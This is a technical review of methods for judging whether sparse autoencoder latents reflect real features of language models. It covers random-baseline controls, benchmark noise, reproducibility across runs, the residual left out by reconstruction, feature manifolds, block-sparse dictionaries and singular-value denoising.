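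Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence that their synthetic results carry over to language models is that several patterns appear in both. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of latent quality but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and probes outperform latents. TopK autoencoders are a counterexample. They led in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, but on Gemma 2 they did no better than other types when compared with partly random controls. Korznikov and colleagues call the lead an artefact of the simplified setup, but that explanation is incomplete, because TopK also led in their run on SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated and hierarchical features.

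Synthetic data can also test the measures that researchers use on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and compared their true scores with versions of several standard measures. One of these, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching off selected latents removes a bias from a classifier. With many latents switched off, autoencoders closer to the true features tended to score worse.

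## How can one tell a real feature from an artefact in a language model?

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures, assuming that latents that match real features would score well. But latents can also score well for other reasons, such as simple patterns in the text or a dictionary so large that some latent fits almost any test.

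### Descriptions, probes and edits

Explained variance is the most common proxy, but it rates only the dictionary as a whole. Three others test the latents more directly.

Automatic interpretation, the kind of test O'Neill and colleagues used, scores how well a machine-written description of a latent predicts its activity on new passages. If half of the passages activate the latent, guessing scores 0.5.

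Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language. The tester selects the latent whose average value differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. Some versions use several latents.

Causal editing tests whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For the statement "Paris is in France", the tester replaces some of the latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and lets the model continue. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at preserving the rest, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

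### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

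The baselines score close to full training, which should win easily if the proxies measured how well training finds features. The soft-frozen decoder baseline scores 0.87 for interpretability, 0.73 for editing and 0.79 for explained variance, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.85 for full training. The frozen decoder baseline scores 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72 for full training. The interpretability scores come from a single run. The other scores are averages over three runs, for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160.

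| Model | Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
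| | Frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

On Gemma, no single baseline matches full training on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across models, layers and designs. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The baselines therefore don't fully match trained autoencoders, although the gaps are small for dictionaries with so many random parts.

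We can learn very little from the editing scores on Llama, because all of them are close to what an edit that does nothing would score. One frozen-decoder autoencoder on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485 for editing. The scores at layer 19 of Gemma, between 0.49 and 0.51, are uninformative for the same reason.

The choice of control also depends on which part of the autoencoder a measure uses. Probing uses the latents' values, not the decoder, so freezing the decoder is a weak control for it. Freezing the encoder is a better control, and on Gemma it lowers probing performance more. The result is still better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

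Directions in the soft-frozen decoder start out random but can still move partway towards real features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with the feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature has essentially no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range. This is true for an exact match, but a partial match may be enough to pass these tests. When they raised the minimum similarity with the random start to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature, explained variance fell to 0.69, the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

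One could defend autoencoders by arguing that they represent concepts through groups of latents rather than single ones. Probing with five latents partly tests this, and fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. Korznikov and colleagues add that accepting this defence would mean giving up the main use of the latents, because researchers label and manipulate them one at a time.

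The experiment shows that good scores on these measures do not prove that a latent's direction matches a real feature. It does not show that trained latents are artefacts, because a dictionary of true features could get much the same scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Untrained transformers

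Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues did this with a one-layer transformer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended it to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations, and scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

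The scores for trained and random transformers overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a trained transformer on pure noise by giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector. The scores then fell almost to chance, so not everything scores high on this test.

A random network can preserve features that are already in its input. If the input is a sparse sum Dz and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result, (WD)z, has the same feature values along new directions, and an autoencoder may recover them. A latent that responds to one word in an untrained transformer then reflects a real property of the text, but not something the transformer learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random non-linear layers make their inputs look sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

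Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained transformers from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. Entropy is low if the latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. It rose in the later layers of trained transformers, as one would expect if those latents represent more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in random ones. High entropy does not prove abstraction, however, since the pure-noise control also had consistently high entropy.

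Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find something extra in trained models. They cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that text differs because its concepts are already sparse in the input, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork may not be.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

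Even a valid measure is of little use if its score changes from run to run. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. To measure noise, he scored the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. He also compared three kinds of measure with the matching scores of the 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench.

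| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | not tested separately |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.016 | cannot be tested |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | cannot be tested |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
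| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Synthetic activations cannot validate automatic interpretation, which needs real text, or causal editing, which needs a real language model. The low noise of these two methods shows only that their results are repeatable.

Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class and checks whether classifiers for related classes are affected less. With 500 latents, its score seems to track dictionary quality, but the correlation was even higher (0.71) when the classes were features that the dictionary was too small to have latents for. With the usual 10 latents, the correlation with quality was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal looks better with 10 latents, but it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, both measures'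 scores fell as autoencoders were trained longer on Gemma, which would imply that training made them worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

Sparse probing was the most dependable measure, particularly the version with 113 datasets, but it becomes too easy when the classifier can use many latents. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

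Small differences between designs are harder still to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining 27, the best variant was different for each seed. An improvement claimed from one training run and one of these scores could easily be luck.

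The noise also affects the comparison with random baselines. The probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 differ by less than the 0.035 needed for a significant difference between two single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, and the difference was still not significant. The baselines may therefore do well partly because the test is too imprecise to distinguish them from trained autoencoders.

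### Agreement between training runs

If a latent reflects something in the language model, one might expect it to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations of Pythia-160M in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder weights and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

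Autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, which shrinks latent values, shared more latents than TopK ones.

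A latent that appears in only one of two training runs can still represent a real feature. If a model has far more features than a dictionary has latents, each run can learn a different subset of the real features. Paulo and Belrose found that unshared latents usually activated rarely and had worse descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.1. They conclude that an autoencoder divides up activations in a useful way but does not provide a complete list of the model's features.

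Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. Agreement was higher than on Pythia. This may be due to the smaller dictionary and the different model, since both studies found that the choice of matching rule made little difference.

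Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction to see which mattered. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Even so, removing the stable ones damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

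Individual unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they occupied similar regions of activation space, so they are not simply random. This could happen if several sets of directions describe the same region about equally well and the starting weights determine which set training finds. That explanation fits the results, but the overlap is not strong evidence for any particular structure, because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's. Two dictionaries can share a region that large and still have little in common.

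More training data might also make latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
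|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction at 5 million activations was already close to that of the 500-million-activation reference, even though almost none of the BatchTopK latents were shared. Other scores, including automatic interpretation, rose and fell without a clear trend. An autoencoder can therefore do well on standard tests long before its latents stabilise.

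These figures do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent, so the runs probably began from the same weights, which would raise the agreement.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it eventually learn the same directions, but only if training finds the best solution and the loss has a single best dictionary. Adding data cannot make the second condition true. Even when both conditions hold, every run might learn the same wrong directions, as in the example of opposite directions in the plane.

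### Controlling false discoveries

Researchers often look for latents related to a particular label, such as whether a film review is positive. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with the label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits these false discoveries with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent, made without looking at the labels. Swapping any latent with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and copies unchanged.

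The method trains one classifier on the latents and their knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the weight of latent j and β̃ⱼ the weight of its knockoff, the test statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A latent that adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label has no advantage over its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. The method selects every latent with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

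(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q.

Enkhbayar applied this to an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity and set q to 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

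The guarantee limits the average share of false latents to 10% over many repetitions, but Enkhbayar describes it as a limit on the share among these particular 129. It also depends on realistic copies. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so a classifier may treat originals and copies differently even when neither is useful. He used a single random seed and reported the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on its training data. The selected latents' statistics were 5.4 times the typical size among the rest, but this is weak support because he selected them for having large statistics.

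The test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French text could be a real feature and still not help predict whether a review is positive. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment may also both fail the test, because each can make the other look redundant. Strongly negative statistics are expected to occur by chance with this method, so latents that have them need not be misleading, contrary to his suggestion.

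A latent can pass the knockoff test without being a real feature. One that mixes sentiment with something unrelated can pass, and so can one with random encoder weights if it happens to carry some information about the label. Applying knockoffs to one of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders would show how often this happens.

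## Is the part that a sparse autoencoder leaves out noise?

Scores for individual latents cover only the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs. The rest, the residual e = x − x̂, can be large. Shi and colleagues note that dictionaries with up to 33.5 million latents explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, so up to 35% may have been left unexplained. Researchers call the residual "dark matter".

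### What the residual could contain

Most simply, the residual may contain features that have no latent. A small dictionary leaves out the rarest features, and an L1 penalty can exclude weak ones from a dictionary of any size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the residual. This can happen if the feature varies widely while all the latents are inactive, and a stronger penalty makes such omissions easier. Autoencoders trained on web text violated these conditions on computer code, which suggests that their residuals on code contain structure a better dictionary could capture.

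Sparse dictionaries are even less suited to dense signals, which are present on nearly every input and spread over many dimensions. Suppose a signal takes independent Gaussian values along 500 perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has a latent for each direction and sign. The dictionary can rebuild the signal exactly with 500 active latents, but the best 50 capture only about 44% of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe a related control by Gao and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian data. Based on the fitted exponents, ten times as many latents would reduce the width-dependent part of the error by about 9% on this data, compared with 45% on activations from GPT-2 small.

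Some features vary along several dimensions, and a dictionary of single directions may cover them only partly. The encoder also introduces errors, including some due to the amortisation gap.

The residual could also contain variation that the network ignores, but training on squared error doesn't favour leaving such variation out. In one case that Shi and colleagues cite, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token position. An ordinary autoencoder still gave it 593 latents, while one trained to preserve the model's output gave it two. A component with little variance can also have a large effect. In a 2026 experiment, Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component that accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance of a language model's concept vectors. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers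 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

### How much a linear map can predict

One way to distinguish these possibilities is to try to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions, but only feature 1 has a latent. The error is then a₂d₂, which equals d₂(d₂·x), so a linear map predicts it exactly. Now suppose feature 1's latent has a threshold of 0.6. The error along d₁ is a₁ below the threshold and zero above it, and no linear map can reproduce this jump. A linear map would predict a dense signal that the dictionary omits entirely, as it does for feature 2.

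*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) applied this test to 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitting each linear map on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. The R² for the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The paper summarises this as the maps predicting about half of the error, but Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is averaged over the vector's entries, so it need not equal the share of the total error explained.

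Shrinkage alone does not explain this predictability. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Linear maps predicted the squared length of the error even better, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Features missing from the autoencoder could explain this. If the error is a sum of perpendicular missing features with values of 0 or 1, its squared length is the number of those features that are active, which is a linear function of the activation.

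Engels and colleagues also examined the remainder, the part of the error that the linear map did not predict. In middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed L0, the predictable error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. In some other layers, the remainder also fell somewhat. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, their fit for the total unexplained share with n latents is

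0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the measured dictionary sizes, and a different kind of autoencoder might go below it. Large and small dictionaries also had the largest errors on the same tokens.

The remainder seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the predictable part does. New autoencoders trained on the remainder left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are modest. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the part, so leaving out the remainder does harm predictions. This doesn't prove that the remainder contains features, because the autoencoder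 may have introduced some of the error itself, and adding that part back would remove the error.

To improve inference, Engels and colleagues then kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search, using the same number of active latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the remainder. A one-step encoder is therefore not the main source of the remainder, at least for dictionaries trained with such an encoder. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier parts of the network predicted 4 to 14% of the remainder, so some of it may come from structure that a single-layer analysis misses.

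Engels and colleagues model the residual as a mixture of unlearned features, a dense component and errors that the autoencoder introduces. Shi and colleagues caution that separating the dense component from the introduced errors requires assuming that a linear map cannot predict those errors. If it can predict some of them, the estimate of the dense component is too high.

### Comparison with random errors of equal size

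In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the error affects the model's output more than its size would suggest. He replaced an activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more, so Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological.

However, a random point may be too mild a comparison. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions, but the output depends on only 100 of them. A random change has about 13% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. A change of the same size that lies entirely within them has 7.7 times as much squared length there, and for small changes the effect on the output probabilities is roughly proportional to that amount. An error can therefore do far more damage than a random change just because it lies in the dimensions where real activations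 vary.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the test with changes that better match the variation in real activations, such as moving toward another real activation. The original gap remained for random points, but the more realistic changes generally had effects closer to those of the reconstructions. In layer 6, one of these changes had nearly the same effect as the reconstructions. The results varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues overstate them slightly when they write that the gap disappears.

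These corrections largely removed the reason for calling the errors pathological, but they don't show that the errors are noise the model ignores. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that the model is more sensitive to changes toward real activations than to random changes. Each real activation sits on a plateau, where small changes barely alter the output. Artificial activations assembled from latents lacked these plateaus, even when their statistics resembled those of real activations. These combinations of latents were therefore missing something about real activations.

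*ScopeSAE* (2026), a preprint, reports that a language model predicted better from the reconstructions than from the original activations, whereas reconstructions usually raise the prediction loss. The residual, which is the part the autoencoder leaves out, was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the loss, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.01. Adding only the perpendicular part of the residual back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33, and *ScopeSAE* concludes that removing this part caused the improvement. But at a cosine of 0.01, the perpendicular part contains about 99.99% of the residual's squared length, so adding it back almost restores the original activation. The experiment therefore mostly repeats the finding that the reconstruction did better. If the result holds, the omitted part was noise for the model's own predictions in this case.

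### Days of the week on a circle

A dictionary can also leave out structure because it looks for the wrong shape. The days of the week are a common example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that the language model Mistral 7B places them around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. If day k has the angle 2πk/7, its coordinates are

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The two coordinates together give the day, though neither means much alone. The day is therefore a multi-dimensional feature, and the curve or surface that its values trace out is called a feature manifold. Such a feature still lies in an ordinary linear subspace, so it contradicts only the idea that each feature needs exactly one direction.

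It is less clear whether the model treats the circle as continuous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that adding "very early" to a phrase such as "on Monday" moved the activations toward the previous day, and adding "very late" moved them toward the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers another explanation, that the context shifts all the days together. It took 32,799 passages ending in a weekday, replaced that day with each of the seven in turn, and compared the versions to separate the effect of the day from that of the shared context. The paper favours separate spokes for the days over a continuous ring.

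Causal tests are also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues report that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. This indicates that the circle carries enough information about the day, but it doesn't show that the model computes with angles. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

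### Why one circle can take many latents

Two directions are enough to describe any point on a circle if their coefficients can be negative. Ordinary latents cannot be negative, so an exact reconstruction along two axes needs four of them, one for each end of each axis. A sparsity penalty favours using even more. With n evenly spaced directions, each point on the circle is a weighted sum of its two nearest directions, and the average L1 penalty for a circle of radius 1 is λ tan(π/n)/(π/n), which falls as n grows.

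| Latents | Average L1 penalty, as a multiple of λ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

Every row assumes perfect reconstruction, so the extra latents only lower the penalty. For the seven weekdays alone, seven latents would reduce it to λ. Each latent would have a clear label, such as "Tuesday", but none would represent the order of the days.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that as they added latents to ReLU autoencoders, each latent covered a smaller arc of the circle, and the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Researchers call this tiling. Latents spent on a common manifold are not available for rare features.

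To estimate this cost, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each feature i, so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of activations that contain the feature, and Lᵢ is its remaining loss. A one-dimensional feature needs only one latent, but the loss on a manifold may keep falling as n^(−β). If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)) and β is smaller than α, manifolds take a growing share of the latents. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were one-dimensional, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

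The circle alone would not cause this, because its excess penalty falls roughly as 1/n², which makes β about 2, well above the α of 0.5 in the simulation. Manifolds with more dimensions are harder to cover. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that when few latents can be active together, the number of directions needed for an accurate reconstruction can grow exponentially with a feature's dimension.

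Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for real networks, so they leave open whether the problem occurs in practice. When they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. One plausible reason is that a fixed bias cannot confine a latent to the same arc at every distance.

In language models, autoencoders seem to combine tiling with a shared set of directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this mixture "dilution". In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for decades and others for final digits. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions was unreliable. For colours,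 days and temperatures, grouping them by statistics on which were active together worked better.

### Treating several directions as one unit

Block-sparse methods build the grouping into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, model an activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + noise, summed over the active blocks g

Each block D_g is a small set of directions, and z_g is a short list of coefficients that can be positive or negative. The length ‖z_g‖ measures how strongly the feature is present, while the direction of z_g gives its position within the block. Two of their three designs keep the k blocks with the greatest length. The third uses soft thresholding on whole blocks:

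z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g

With θ = 0.2, thresholding the coefficients (0.6, 0.8) together gives (0.48, 0.64). The vector's length shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but its angle doesn't change, so a point on the weekday circle stays at the same angle. Thresholding each coefficient separately would give (0.4, 0.6) and turn the point by about three degrees.

Grouping directions into blocks also reduces the number of bits needed to record which ones are active. With three directions per block, selecting 20 of 8,192 blocks takes about 199 bits, while selecting the same number of directions individually, 60 of 24,576, takes about 603. Fel and colleagues also count the bits needed for the coefficients, the residual and the dictionary, and still find that blocks describe activations of the vision model DINOv3 more compactly than single directions do. The blocks used about three dimensions on average,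 even when 16 were available.

On synthetic sums of manifolds, all three designs had a recovery R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder. In the image classifier InceptionV1, different neurons and autoencoder latents respond to curves at different angles, while a single block covered every angle.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found less complete recovery on another synthetic test, which had 64 straight and 64 curved features, with four active at a time. Blocks had an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Grouping the autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to 0.65, or 0.59 when features were correlated, so part of the original gap came from comparing blocks with individual latents.

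Some features still split across two blocks, even when there was exactly one block per feature. Both blocks responded to the same feature early in training, then moved apart until each captured a nearly perpendicular part of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not fully understand why, but they reduced the splitting by skipping any block that overlaps too much with a stronger one already selected, and the share of manifolds recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90. In real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses annotated objects in images to guide the grouping, because groups from other methods can mix unrelated regions.

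Most of this evidence comes from vision. Dalili and Mahdavi applied a related method to GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and report less absorption than with ordinary autoencoders. But fitting manifolds better might not remove the remainder that Engels and colleagues measured, because it may come mainly from dense signals or the autoencoder's own errors. Repeating the Engels linear-prediction test on block dictionaries for language models would help settle this.

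### Errors across several layers

Replacing activations at several layers makes small errors matter more. The first reconstruction changes the input to the next layer, so the next autoencoder receives an activation unlike those it was trained on and adds its own error. Ten errors, each 10% as long as the activation, add up to about 32% of its length if they point in unrelated directions and 100% if they all point the same way. Later layers may also amplify or reduce these errors, so these figures are only a rough guide.

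Researchers often keep each layer's residual as an error node, an unexplained component, so that they can study a network's computation without this build-up. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Marks and colleagues in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the explained circuit, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) measured how often explanations pass through error nodes in an 18-layer model. They used transcoders, networks that predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse latents. They compared transcoders that each predict a single layer's output with a version whose latents can also contribute directly to later layers. The replacement score below is the weighted share of paths from input to output that avoid all error nodes, and the completeness score is the corresponding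 share for single connections.

| Transcoders | Completeness | Average path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer each | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| Across layers | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.61 |

Compounding the share explained at each step reproduces these replacement scores fairly well. If 78% of the influence avoids error nodes at each of 3.7 steps, about 0.78^3.7, or 40%, avoids them along the whole path. For the other version, the figure is 0.80^2.3, or 60%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from shorter paths, since the share explained at each step changes little.

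On a single prompt, adding the error nodes back makes the replacement model match the original model exactly. This match is guaranteed no matter how much of the computation passes through the error nodes, so it is not evidence that the latents explain the original model's behaviour.

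## Can activations be denoised without assuming sparse features?

Sparse dictionaries assume that few features are active on any one input, so they handle dense signals badly. Low-rank methods and diffusion models do not need this assumption. Low-rank methods assume that the signal occupies only a few dimensions, and diffusion models learn from examples which activations are typical.

### Keeping the strongest components

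Take n activations from one layer, subtract their average, and write them side by side as the columns of a matrix Y with m rows. If n is at least m, the singular value decomposition splits this matrix into m terms:

Y = y₁u₁v₁ᵀ + y₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + yₘuₘvₘᵀ

Each uᵢ is a principal component, a unit direction in activation space perpendicular to all the others. The entries of vᵢ show how strongly each activation contains that direction, and the singular value yᵢ measures the direction's overall strength. The variance of the activations along uᵢ is yᵢ²/n. Principal component truncation keeps only the r terms with the largest singular values.

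People often choose r by plotting the singular values and cutting where they level off. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derive a rule instead. They assume that Y = X + σZ, where X has low rank and the entries of Z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A large matrix of pure noise also has singular values, but almost none of them exceed

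(1 + √β)√n σ, where β = m/n

A component is worth keeping only if it is somewhat above this noise edge, because noise also changes its direction. For a square matrix, the edge is 2√n σ and the best cut-off is (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.31√n σ. If σ is unknown, 2.858 times the median singular value serves as the cut-off.

This rule is hard thresholding applied to singular values. In *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (2014), Gavish and Donoho find that reducing the singular values gradually works better. For a square matrix, the rule with the lowest squared error replaces each singular value y with √(y² − 4nσ²), or with zero if y is below the edge.

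One of their simulated matrices has 100 rows, 100 columns and two true singular values, 2.5 and 1.7 in units of √n σ. Noise raises the observed values to about 2.9 and 2.29. Their formulas give these results, with errors in units of nσ²:

| Rule | Estimate for 2.5 | Estimate for 1.7 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both components | 2.90 | 2.29 | 5.5 |
| Hard threshold at 2.31 | 2.90 | 0 | 5.4 |
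| Soft threshold of 2 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 5.6 |
| Optimal shrinkage | 2.10 | 1.11 | 3.5 |

The best estimates are below the true values. The observed directions have cosine similarities of only 0.92 and 0.81 with the true ones, so using the full strengths would add too much along the wrong directions. Shrinkage, which is a defect in an L1 autoencoder, here compensates for uncertainty about the directions. The best amount of shrinkage depends on the measure of error. If the error is the largest singular value of the error matrix, the best rule for a square matrix restores the true values of 2.5 and 1.7 exactly, and *Optimal singular value shrinkage for operator norm loss* (2020) derives the rule for other shapes.

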